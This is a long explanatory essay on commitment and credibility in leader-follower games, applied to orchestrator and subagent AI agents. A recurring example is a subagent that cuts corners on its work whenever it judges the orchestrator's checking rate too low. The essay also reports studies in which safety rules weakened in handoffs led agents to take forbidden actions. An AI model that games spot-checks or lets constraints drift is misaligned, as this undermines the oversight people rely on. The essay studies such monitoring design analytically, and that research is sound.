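The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is Up and Left, with payoffs of 1 and 1, the same as if the follower saw nothing. The same reasoning applies to a checking rate: if a subagent is certain the orchestrator has bound itself to 0.30, it will dismiss a report of 0.10 as garbled, so the orchestrator could bind itself to a rate of zero and get a payoff of 10.

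The second step of the argument depends on the follower being certain. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Conitzer's game, with an error rate ε of at most 1/4, the leader plays Down with probability 1 − ε in this equilibrium, so it deviates as often as the channel errs. Because the leader sometimes plays Up, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the report. A report of "Up" is equally likely to be true or false, which leaves the follower indifferent between Left and Right. The follower always plays Right after "Down", and after "Up" it plays Right with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), which makes the leader indifferent too. The leader keeps most of its advantage, averaging 1.99 with 1% noise and 1.875 with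 10% noise.

A third equilibrium is close to the payoffs of 1 and 1, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine what the players will do. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players select among equilibria to argue for the one near the Stackelberg outcome. For games with several leaders and followers, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, for generic payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise approximately survives small noise, though not necessarily the one the leader would pick.

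### An experiment with envelopes

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, created the same incentives as Conitzer's game. In the first three sessions, 120 economics students played five rounds each, always against a new opponent, with 40 students at each of three noise levels. In the noisy sessions, the leader stuck their choice to the inside of an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower read the outside, chose, and only then opened the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10% noise.

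| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders | Chose the Stackelberg action in the first round | Chose it in the last round |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0% | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Bagwell's prediction fits only the inexperienced players who faced 10% noise. Across the noisy sessions, followers mostly took the report at face value, answering a report of the Stackelberg action with the other action in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned that committing was worthwhile. Without noise, some leaders drifted away from the Stackelberg action, which Huck and Müller attributed to boredom. The behaviour of experienced leaders was compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but followers received too few reports of the other action for a good test of whether they behaved as it predicts.

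In Müller, Spiegel and Güth's *Noisy leadership* (2002), followers saw the leader's move either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see the move, though they didn't fully exploit their advantage.

So noise alone probably doesn't make a commitment fail. But the students opened the envelopes after every round, so they could learn how reliable the reports were. A subagent that starts with a fresh context gets no such practice, so its situation may be closer to the students' first round than to their last.

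### When looking has a cost

Learning the policy may also use some of a follower's resources, such as the tokens a subagent needs to read a long file of rules. Morgan and Várdy (2013) proved in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, including the usual model of a leading firm that sets its quantity first, if the follower must give up even a small amount of payoff to see the leader's action, the resulting payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible.

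The blog post *The Paradox of Commitment* (2014) describes a game in which commitment would benefit both sides, but the follower must pay to observe it. Each side gets 3 if the leader commits and the follower goes along, and 2 in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A follower that expects the leader to commit won't pay to check. The leader can then cheat and get 4, so the follower stops trusting it and both end up with 2. The post suggests that the follower could commit itself to looking by paying for the observation in advance.

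The post treats this as the only equilibrium, which is true only if the players don't randomise. Suppose an orchestrator in the checking game must choose between two binding rules, one that checks 30% of tasks and one that checks nothing, and reading the rule lowers the subagent's payoff by 0.1. There is an equilibrium in which the orchestrator picks the empty rule 5% of the time and the subagent reads the rule 6% of the time, working properly unless it finds the empty one. Reading raises the subagent's payoff by 2 when the rule is empty, an average gain of 0.1, which exactly offsets the 0.1 it loses by reading. The orchestrator's expected payoff is 9.4 with either rule, since the empty one gives it 10 when the subagent doesn't read it and 0 when it does. The subagent therefore needs to read the rule only occasionally for the commitment to keep its value.

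This doesn't work in the compute game. Agent 1 has a single best amount for any given chance that its peers will look, so it never randomises. Its peers can therefore predict the amount without looking, and agent 1 earns 36 again. Commitment is more robust to a cost of looking when followers can't predict what they would see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy found that commitment is worthless at any cost of looking if a follower can pay to see only how much effort the leader made. If the follower can instead see how effective that effort was, commitment keeps its full value as long as the cost is low enough. They also showed in the 2013 paper that commitment regains value when players are not fully rational.

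### Estimating the policy from past checks

Often the follower cannot see the leader's policy and has to infer the checking rate from how often the leader has checked before. A record of past checks can also give the leader a reason to keep its promise, but here the leader is bound, and the only difficulty is inferring the policy from the record. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, analysed a follower that sees N past actions, takes the observed frequencies as the leader's policy and best responds to them.

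In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader's payoff is p if it plays its first action with probability p up to 1/2, and −p above that, because the follower then switches. The best commitment is p = 1/2, which should give the leader 1/2. But if the follower estimates p from any odd number of the leader's actions, the observed frequency is above 1/2 half the time, so the leader averages zero. More observations don't help, because the more precise estimate is still above 1/2 half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai proved that when a leader with two actions has a mixed optimum at which its payoff jumps, a loss of this kind persists for any finite number of observations above some threshold. Zero-sum games have no such jump, and in them the leader can even gain when the follower misreads its policy.

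The checking game does have the jump. Suppose the orchestrator is bound to a checking rate of 0.30 and the subagent sees ten past tasks. About 38% of the time, the orchestrator will have checked two or fewer of them, so the subagent will conclude that the rate is below 1/4 and cut corners. With a hundred past tasks, the subagent makes this mistake about 11% of the time. If b is the probability of the mistake and c is the true checking rate, the orchestrator's average payoff is (1 − b)(10 − 2c) + 4bc.

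| True rate | Misread, 10 tasks seen | Payoff | Misread, 100 tasks seen | Payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.25 | 53% | 5.03 | 46% | 5.58 |
| 0.30 | 38% | 6.26 | 11% | 8.47 |
| 0.37 | 22% | 7.54 | 0.4% | 9.23 |
| 0.58 | 2% | 8.73 | almost never | 8.84 |

A checking rate of 0.30 would give the orchestrator a payoff of 9.4 if the subagent knew the rate exactly. If the subagent has seen only ten tasks, the same rate gives the orchestrator less than the 6.67 it would get with no commitment. A higher rate makes misreadings rarer but requires more checks, and the best rate is about 0.58 when the subagent has seen ten tasks and 0.37 when it has seen a hundred. If the subagent has seen only one task, the orchestrator should always check, which gives it a payoff of 8.

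Muthukumar and Sahai's general remedy is also to move the leader's commitment away from the boundary, by a distance that shrinks as the follower sees more. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They also proved that the leader can't gain much by being deliberately hard to predict, because any gain over the Stackelberg payoff shrinks at the same rate. In simulations of random games between a defender and an attacker with five targets, the textbook commitment did badly on average and the adjusted one came close to the ideal.

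An orchestrator could reduce the noise without checking more tasks overall by checking exactly three randomly chosen tasks in every block of ten. Its record would then show a 30% checking rate in every complete block. But a subagent that has already seen three checks in the current block would know it can safely skimp on the rest.

The subagent also needs the record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent that played a game eight times and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and inherited only a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what they gained from the full history. Agents that inherited the full record did as well as the single agent. A checking rate takes many rounds to see, so a short note from the previous subagent is a poor way to pass it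 on.

### How a policy reaches the bottom of a tree

In the mixed hierarchies of Khan and colleagues, an agent at the bottom responds to the policies of all the leaders above it. In a tree of language-model agents, the bottom agent usually learns of the top agent's policy from a task message written by a middle agent. Even if the top agent is bound to its policy, that message is a non-binding announcement by the middle agent, which may omit the policy, change it, or overstate how often work is checked in order to get better work.

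Middle agents can lose parts of a policy even when they have no motive to, and how much they lose depends heavily on whether they copy a message or rework it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing twelve facts through six agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's message and had to reissue the whole brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format, and nearly all the loss came when the first agent put the brief into the format. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% survived. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway along the chain, it survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, so later agents are unlikely to repair a policy that an earlier one has altered.

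Summaries are much riskier. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rules that forbid an action until someone resolves a problem, such as a missing security approval. One model correctly identified the problem, a model then wrote a handoff, and a separate model acted on that handoff.

| Handoff | Rule lost or weakened | Forbidden action taken |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Rule passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
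| Summary of a summary | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Often the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift", where a rule remains in the text but no longer governs what agents do. Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the rule and had the model simulate every step of the repeated summaries in a single response, so their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They tested prohibitions, and note that commitments would need separate measures. A leader's promise to check seems at least as easy to drop, since the subagent can finish its task without knowing about the promise.

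The top agent may also pass on instructions badly or forget them. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found that orchestrators often added false details when they delegated web searches. One turned a question about a book into a question about a film. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator left out the name of a data field, so the subagent's program never read the contract it was supposed to review. On long jobs, an agent can also lose instructions when its context window fills up and it replaces the old text with its own summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one of three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build.

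*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the damage as a constant loss at each step. If every agent loses 3% of the original intent, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The experiments don't fit this pattern well. Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing after the first step, while a bad summary can disable a rule in a single step. How agents write their messages therefore probably matters more than the number of layers.

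Suppose that in the checking game the top agent has a rule of checking 30% of the work at the bottom, and that a subagent that hasn't heard of the rule assumes nobody checks. If the rule fails to reach the subagent with probability d, the top agent's average payoff is 9.4 − 8.2d. It still gets about 8.2 when the rule fails to arrive 14% of the time, and it does better than without commitment as long as the rule arrives more than two thirds of the time.

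The most promising repair is to give the bottom agent the original text as well as the summary. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) passed mathematics problems through four stages, each run by the same model. In the worst case, a model solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage saw only the previous stage's message and 55.5% when each stage also saw the original problem. When only one stage could see the problem again, all seven models tested did better if it was the stage after the lossy message rather than the one before it. When Sun and colleagues added the full rule back to damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

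Claude Code already has a route of this kind, since most types of subagent load the project's instruction files directly. A checking policy in those files reaches every layer without being summarized along the way, though this doesn't prove that the orchestrator will follow it. Publishing the code that runs the checks can come closer to proof.

### When followers see the move and still do not follow

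A fully visible and irreversible move can fail too if the followers have information of their own. In Kyriazis and Lou's *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023), a leader and its followers each decide whether to join a project. The leader knows the project's quality θ, moves first and cannot withdraw. The followers see its move, but each has only a private, noisy estimate of θ. An agent that joins gets θ − 1 plus the fraction of the other agents that join, and one that stays out gets zero.

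With two followers and θ = 0.2, everyone gets 0.2 if all three join. A follower that joins with only the leader gets −0.3, and a leader that nobody follows gets −0.8. All three want the same outcome, so the leader has no reason to deceive anyone. The followers can therefore infer from its move that it thinks the project is worthwhile.

Kyriazis and Lou proved that this is enough when the followers' own estimates are sufficiently vague. Each follower then relies on the leader's move and expects the other to do the same, so joining a worthwhile project is the only reasonable choice. If the estimates are precise, each follower gives more weight to its own and has to guess what the other has concluded. Staying out can then be reasonable even when all of them know the project is good, and a leader that fears this may not join either. Similarly, two subagents that have each inspected a codebase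 closely could hesitate to join a migration the orchestrator has already begun, because each worries that the other will keep to the old interface.

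## When repeated dealings make a promise credible

An orchestrator that will face the same situation again has a reason to keep its word that it would not have in a single round. Suppose it plays the checking game repeatedly, each time with a new subagent that can see how the earlier rounds went. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the orchestrator gives to a payoff one round from now, compared with the same payoff today. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round. A payoff of 1 in every later round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today.

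### A promise with the draws on record

Suppose the orchestrator promises to check with probability 1/4. A random draw, which the subagent can't see while it works, determines whether a check is due. Afterwards, the draw and the orchestrator's action are recorded. Subagents work properly until the record shows that the orchestrator skipped a check that was due, and then everyone returns to the Nash equilibrium permanently.

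Skipping a due check saves the orchestrator 2 now but lowers its payoff from 9.5 to 6.67 in every later round, a loss of 2.83 each time. It therefore keeps its promise if 2 ≤ 2.83 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 12/29, or about 0.41. If δ is the chance of another round, the orchestrator needs to expect only 0.71 further rounds. A promise to check every task needs a δ of at least 0.6, because the orchestrator then gets only 8 per round from being trusted and has less to lose.

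A short record can also make the promise credible, for example when subagents see only the last few rounds and withhold their trust while a skipped check is still visible.

| Rounds the subagent can see | Smallest δ at which the promise holds |
| :- | :- |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| All | 0.41 |

A known last round is more damaging than a short record. The orchestrator has nothing to lose by skipping a check in the last round, so the last subagent ignores the promise. Nothing the orchestrator does in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so the promise fails there too, and so on back to the first round. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives this argument for the prisoner's dilemma, and it applies to any game with only one Nash equilibrium. An orchestrator with a fixed list of twenty subtasks therefore has more trouble making its promises credible than one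 with an open-ended stream.

Even when dealings have no fixed end, the orchestrator's promise may not be credible. If subagents ignore its record of keeping promises, the orchestrator has no reason to keep them, and the subagents are then right to ignore the record. Repeated dealings can therefore support an equilibrium without trust as well as one with it.

### If nobody can verify the draw

If the record shows only which tasks the orchestrator checked, followers can't tell whether it skipped a task because of the draw or because it broke its promise. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, proved that this limits what even a very patient leader can earn from followers that each play once. In the checking game the limit is 8. To see why, let V be the highest average payoff per round that any equilibrium gives the orchestrator, where the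 average weights the current round by 1 − δ and the future by δ.

1. A subagent works properly only if it expects a check with a probability of at least 1/4. An orchestrator that never checks in the first round gets 0 there, so in its best equilibrium it must sometimes check.
2. When it checks, it gets at most 8 in that round and averages at most V afterwards.
3. It is willing to check only if checking does as well for it as not checking. So V is at most 8(1 − δ) + δV, which means that V is at most 8.

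The orchestrator gains 2 whenever it doesn't check, so later subagents have to take back that gain to keep it willing to check. With δ = 0.9, for example, a public lottery could end all trust with probability 1/6 after each unchecked task, and never after a checked one. The orchestrator then averages exactly 8, the same as if it always checked, and trust eventually collapses even though nobody has cheated. Fudenberg and colleagues show that followers can manage without the lottery by keeping a running total of the leader's payoffs and punishing the leader when the total exceeds a target. The limit disappears only for a leader that doesn't discount at all, since a finite run of bad rounds has no effect on its long-run average.

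Publishing the draws afterwards can therefore raise a patient orchestrator's payoff by up to 1.5 per task, from 8 to 9.5. Fudenberg and colleagues count a player's randomising as observable if the others can inspect the random device afterwards. The arrangement with the recorded draws requires only that.

### What a small doubt about the leader can do

So far the subagents have known exactly what the orchestrator wants. Reputation theory instead supposes they see a small chance that it is a committed type, an agent that follows one policy whatever happens. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers the single action to which the leader would most like to commit. It shows that if followers assign any positive probability to the leader being a type that always plays this action, then in every Nash equilibrium a patient enough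 leader gets at least nearly what the commitment would give it.

In the checking game, this action is to check every task. Suppose the subagents initially think there is one chance in a thousand that the orchestrator always checks. A subagent cuts corners only if it puts the probability of a check at 1/4 or less. Each time the orchestrator checks anyway, the probability that it always checks at least quadruples, by Bayes' rule. After four such checks, this probability is at least 256/1000, which is above 1/4, so every later subagent works properly.

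An orchestrator with ordinary payoffs can imitate the committed type, in which case it gets 4 instead of 8 on at most four tasks. Every equilibrium must give it at least as much as imitation would, so with δ = 0.99 it gets at least 7.84, whatever else the subagents believe about it. This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the orchestrator. A known last round is also no longer a problem, because over exactly twenty tasks imitation guarantees an average of 7.2, which is still better than 6.67.

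*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the theorem to policies that followers can't observe exactly, including mixed strategies. Oddly, as Fudenberg and colleagues had pointed out, the orchestrator can do better when subagents are unsure of its motives. It can't get more than 8 if they are sure of its motives and can't verify its draws, but a patient orchestrator can get close to 9.5 if they think it might be a type that always checks at some rate slightly above 1/4.

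Mixed policies take much longer to establish, though. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, present a short proof by Olivier Gossner that shows how long. It uses relative entropy, which measures how strongly an average observation favours the true probabilities over a follower's mistaken ones. For a true checking rate c and a subagent that expects 1/4, the relative entropy is

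d = c · ln(c / 0.25) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c) / 0.75).

If the subagents initially assign probability μ to the orchestrator being the type that checks at rate c, and it does check at that rate, their expected total prediction error is at most ln(1/μ). On each task where a subagent cuts corners, its prediction error is at least d, so the expected number of such tasks is at most ln(1/μ)/d. The table uses μ = 1/1000 for each rate.

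| Checking rate | Payoff once trusted | Expected tasks with cut corners, at most | Guaranteed payoff, δ = 0.999 | Guaranteed payoff, δ = 0.9999 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.30 | 9.4 | 1,079 | 1.2 | 8.52 |
| 0.40 | 9.2 | 128 | 8.23 | 9.10 |
| 0.50 | 9.0 | 48 | 8.66 | 8.97 |
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 5 | 7.98 | 8.00 |

These are worst cases, and an actual equilibrium may be much better. The pattern makes sense, because a rate of 0.30 is so close to 0.25 that subagents need a long record to tell them apart. Followers in Muthukumar and Sahai's model have the same difficulty when they estimate a policy from a sample. The initial doubt matters fairly little, since lowering μ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the numbers in the third column.

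Publishing the draws helps here too, because the subagents can then see each time whether a check that was due took place. For a rate of 0.30, the figure falls from 1,079 to 126.

Reputation also depends on followers seeing how the leader behaves. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer first decides whether to buy and the firm then decides how hard to work. If customers never buy, the firm can't show them that it works hard, and its payoff can stay at zero even though customers think it might be committed to high effort. An orchestrator that promises not to penalise honest reports of failure could have the same problem, because if every subagent hides its failures, the orchestrator never has a chance to keep its promise.

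Followers may also have other evidence about the leader, such as published evaluations of the model. Mailath and Samuelson report a result by Ju Hu for followers that receive a noisy signal of the leader's type each round, whatever the leader does. In the checking game, if each signal is right 70% of the time, a very patient orchestrator can still guarantee itself about 7.0 by always checking. If each signal is right 75% of the time, the guarantee falls to 6.4, less than its Nash equilibrium payoff. So good evaluations can undermine a reputation that the orchestrator could otherwise have built by imitation.

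### Followers that stay around

These theorems assume that each follower plays once. A subagent that works with the same orchestrator for a long time may expect the orchestrator to keep its policy and still not give the response the policy is meant to produce, because the subagent takes into account the later effects of its response.

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with an example adapted from Klaus Schmidt. The leader's favourite action gives both players 10 if the follower plays its best response. Another response gives the follower 9 and the leader, say, −6. The follower thinks the leader is ordinary with probability 0.8 and committed to the favourite action with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the leader is an enforcer that punishes the follower forever unless it alternates between the two responses. Alternating gives the follower an average of 9.5. Always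 playing the best response gives it 10 if the leader isn't an enforcer but at most 1 if it is, so at most 9.1 on average. The follower therefore keeps alternating and never finds out which leader it has, and the leader averages 2 instead of 10.

The guarantee survives if the leader's policy already holds the follower to the lowest payoff the leader can force on it, since the follower then has no worse punishment to fear. The checking game meets this condition because a subagent can always get 3 by working properly, and checking at a rate of 1/4 or higher keeps it from getting more. A reputation for checking should therefore work on long-lived subagents too, if the orchestrator is much more patient than they are.

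Reputation works less well for policies that leave a long-lived follower with more than it could secure for itself. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a lower bound on the leader's payoff for any single action the leader might be committed to, and finds that this bound is generally lower than the one for followers that play once. In the format game, where the orchestrator prefers JSON and the subagent prefers CSV, a reputation for always using JSON guarantees a patient orchestrator 2 per round against short-lived subagents, but only 4/3 against a long-lived one. The long-lived subagent can secure 2/3 per round whatever the orchestrator does, and it gets that much by matching JSON only two times out of three.

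### Why reputations wear away

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when followers see the leader's actions only through noisy signals, the leader can't permanently keep a reputation for a policy unless it would also follow that policy in an equilibrium of the game where followers know its type. The same is true when followers see every action but the policy is mixed, as with a checking rate of 0.30.

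The reason is that an orchestrator with a strong reputation loses almost nothing by skipping a check. If the subagents are almost certain that it is committed to a checking rate of 0.30, one more unchecked task hardly changes their minds. The orchestrator therefore checks slightly less often than a committed one would. No single omission reveals this, but over thousands of tasks the shortfall shows up in the frequency of checks, and the subagents eventually learn that the orchestrator is an ordinary one. Play then settles into an equilibrium of the game in which the subagents have no doubt about the orchestrator's type.

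This is consistent with the theorem that guarantees a patient leader nearly 9.5 because, as Cripps and colleagues explain, the two results take different limits. Fudenberg and Levine fix the followers' initial doubt and make the leader more and more patient. Cripps and colleagues fix both the doubt and the leader's patience, then look far into the future. The leader can get a high average payoff because the good rounds come early and it discounts the bad ones that follow. Someone who relies on the work of the ten-thousandth subagent has no reason to discount the later rounds in the same way.

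A reputation for checking every task, or for following published draws, can last because a single deviation exposes the orchestrator at once. An orchestrator with a δ above 0.42 can use published draws to keep a checking rate of 0.30 indefinitely and get 9.4 per task. A reputation can also last if something keeps renewing followers' doubt about the leader's type. Cripps and colleagues mention models in which that type changes at random from time to time, so followers never become sure of it and the leader always has a reason to maintain its reputation.

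### The right to overrule

An orchestrator may also want to promise that it will leave a decision to a subagent. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can't formally hand over such a decision because the boss can always overturn it. A subordinate's authority is therefore informal, and it lasts only while the boss has more to gain from future dealings than from stepping in now.

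For example, an orchestrator might promise to accept every design a subagent produces. If the subagent believes the promise, it works hard and produces a design for every task. Four in five designs are worth 10 to the orchestrator and the fifth is worth −5, for an average of 7 per task. If the subagent expects the orchestrator to reject the bad designs, it puts in less effort and produces designs for only half the tasks, in the same proportions, so the orchestrator averages 4 per task. Rejecting a bad design saves the orchestrator 5 now but lowers its average payoff by 3 in each later round, so it keeps its promise only if δ is at least 5/8.

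Now suppose that the orchestrator can't tell a good design from a bad one before accepting it. Every design is worth 7 to it on average, so it has no reason to reject any and would keep its promise even without future dealings. More generally, Baker and colleagues point out that what a boss knows affects both the quality of its decisions and how tempted it is to break its promises. An orchestrator that reads only a subagent's summary may, in this respect, be easier to trust than one that reads the whole record. In the checking game, however, the same ignorance lets the subagent cut corners.

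This description fits orchestrators at least as well as it fits human bosses, because a subagent cannot stop an orchestrator from taking back a delegated decision.

### Records, copies and updates

A subagent that exists for one task and remembers nothing is much like the short-lived follower in the theorems, which has no memory of its own either. For the leader's reputation to matter, that follower only has to see what happened in earlier rounds, so the important question is who keeps the record.

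If the orchestrator writes the record into the task message, the record is just another announcement, because an orchestrator that skips checks could also report that it made them. The software that runs the agents would have to log the draws and the checks, and show the result to each new subagent. For the arguments above, a subagent needs only two counts, such as "Checks due: 41, checks made: 41", which would fit even in the short notes of the handover experiment described earlier.

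The order of the work also matters. If a reviewer launches ten verifiers at once, none of them can see how it treated the others, so they have no earlier rounds to judge it by. A middle agent that launches two subagents and then finishes has few later dealings that a broken promise could harm. Reputation is therefore likely to be weakest in the middle layers of a tree, where agents last for only one job, and stronger at the top.

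Even the top orchestrator may last for only one session, but the model, the tool built on it and the company behind them continue. If subagents judge all copies of a model by a common record, the copies build a reputation much faster than one could alone, since a hundred of them can produce 126 tasks' worth of evidence after one or two tasks each. But a copy that cares only about its own session can break a promise and leave the others to bear most of the loss. If it instead gives the payoffs of ten copies, itself included, equal weight, and subagents stop trusting all ten after a breach, the smallest δ that supports the promise falls from 0.41 to about 0.07. Whether a given model's copies care about one another's payoffs in this way depends on its training, and can't be determined from the theory.

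The committed type is also more plausible when the leader is a model. Mailath and Samuelson call for a better account of which committed types followers should consider likely, since the results depend on it. If training leaves a model with a fixed habit of checking, that model is literally a committed type. Its developer can measure the habit, but the subagents would still need some way to learn about it.

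After an update, the orchestrator's record may describe a different agent. If a new version replaces the orchestrator's model after 500 tasks, the old version may not have had time to establish a rate of 0.30 from its unverified checks, for which the bound was 1,079 tasks with cut corners, but it would have had plenty of time to establish that it checks everything. An announced replacement date is also a known last round for any version that doesn't care about its successor. But updates also renew the doubt about the orchestrator's type, which Cripps and colleagues found a lasting reputation needs. If subagents give the new version some credit for the old one's record but don't fully trust it, the new version has a reason to keep the promise too.

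## Binding the leader by code, contract or payment

A leader needs many tasks to build a reputation, and followers must be able to see its record. Software, contracts and payments can bind a leader to its commitments from the first task.

### Rules that the orchestrator cannot edit

A person can install a hook that draws a random number after each finished task and reruns the tests 30% of the time. The orchestrator then gets the 9.4 that it could not get by merely announcing that rate. This works only if the orchestrator can't edit the hook and the subagent can't see the draw while it works. A failed test must also have a consequence that affects how the subagent behaves, so logging failures is not enough if nobody reads the log.

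Freezing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is a looser commitment. It fixes how the orchestrator responds to each input, but a new instruction in the prompt can still change what it does. Freezing also locks in any bad habits from training. For example, an orchestrator that has learned to check 10% of tasks would get 0.4 per task from a subagent that knows this, compared with 6.67 in the Nash equilibrium.

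*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats commitment as a training procedure in which the leader learns in a slow outer loop and the follower in a fast inner loop. The designer fixes the leader's policy, trains the follower until it stops improving, measures the leader's payoff against that follower, adjusts the leader slightly and repeats. If both agents train at the same speed, neither leads and the game is simultaneous.

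A simultaneous player considers only the direct effect of changing its policy, while a leader also considers how the follower will react. When two agents in the compute game choose simultaneously, each uses 8 units. At that point, a small increase by agent 1 has no direct effect on its payoff, but agent 2 would cut its use by half as much as agent 1 adds, which raises agent 1's payoff by 4 for each unit added. A leader therefore keeps expanding until the two effects cancel, at 12 units. The method is less reliable in the checking game. Above a rate of 1/4, every small reduction in checking looks like an improvement, so training this way would lower the rate until the subagent suddenly started cutting corners.

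The example in Garrido-Merchán's monograph is Conitzer's game with one unit added to each of the leader's payoffs. Garrido-Merchán wrongly claims that a leader that could commit only to definite actions would gain nothing from commitment in this game, although committing to Down would raise its payoff by 1.

According to the monograph, freezing a leader's weights is one way to make its commitment credible, but the leader isn't committed if someone can retrain it. Credibility therefore depends on who controls the training, which the payoff table doesn't show.

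### Subagents that learn from results

A leader may not need to convince its followers if they learn from experience. A learner's regret is the total payoff that the best single action in hindsight would have earned, minus what the learner actually got. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader facing such a learner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff by playing a steady policy.

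The leader adds a small margin to its best commitment, so that the response it wants is strictly best. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose the others often. In the checking game with a checking rate of 0.30, each task on which the subagent cuts corners adds 0.4 to its regret on average. If its total regret over 10,000 tasks is at most 200, it can cut corners on at most 200/0.4 = 500, and the orchestrator's average payoff is at least 8.99. The leader needs a wider margin when the learner is slower. With the same limit on regret, a checking rate of about 0.35 raises the guarantee to 9.10.

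The subagent doesn't have to hear or believe any announcement, but the result does require other things of it:

- It must learn over many tasks, with feedback on how its choices turned out.
- Some policy of the leader must make the wanted response strictly best. This rules out the subagent that is indifferent to documenting its code.

Nothing binds the leader here either. Suppose the orchestrator checks 30% of 1,000 tasks and then stops checking. If the subagent always picks the action with the better record, it keeps working properly for another 200 tasks, until cutting corners has an equally good record. The orchestrator's average payoff over the 1,200 tasks is then exactly 9.5, the same as if it had committed to checking 1/4 of them. Deng and colleagues proved that no strategy beats the Stackelberg payoff by a lasting amount when the learner has only two actions.

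With three actions, a leader can exploit some learners. In this example from Deng and colleagues, ε is a small positive number and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg payoff is 0. Suppose ε = 0.01, and the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. The leader then switches to Bottom, and Left loses its small lead after five rounds. Middle would now give the learner 1 per round, but its total is still far behind because of its losses in the first half, so the learner plays Right almost until round 1,000. The leader collects about 990, or nearly 1 per round.

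A stronger kind of learner, one with no swap regret, resists such steering. It couldn't have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example fails this test, because playing Middle wherever it played Right would have gained it almost 500. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a leader can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff per round against a learner with no swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cautions that the leader's advantage can take very long to disappear, and that learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves. Learners that follow past totals also have some protection, because they are hard to exploit. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always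 find a plan close to the best one against them.

Language models aren't reliably no-regret learners. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reports that pretrained models can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), however, proves that under certain assumptions, agents that update their beliefs from past play eventually respond almost optimally to the strategies they face. Both results concern agents that see a history of play, which a subagent with a fresh context doesn't have.

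Such a subagent may still have learned to work properly during training, for example if its training environment checked 30% of its work. But once its weights are frozen, it may no longer respond to the orchestrator's real checking rate, and an orchestrator that knows this does best by not checking at all. The steady policy then has to come from whoever runs the training.

### Paying for results

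A leader can also promise to pay for particular outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader that commits to a policy and a list of payments at the same time. Each payment lowers the leader's payoff and raises a follower's by the same amount. This is their example, with the leader's payoff first:

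| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
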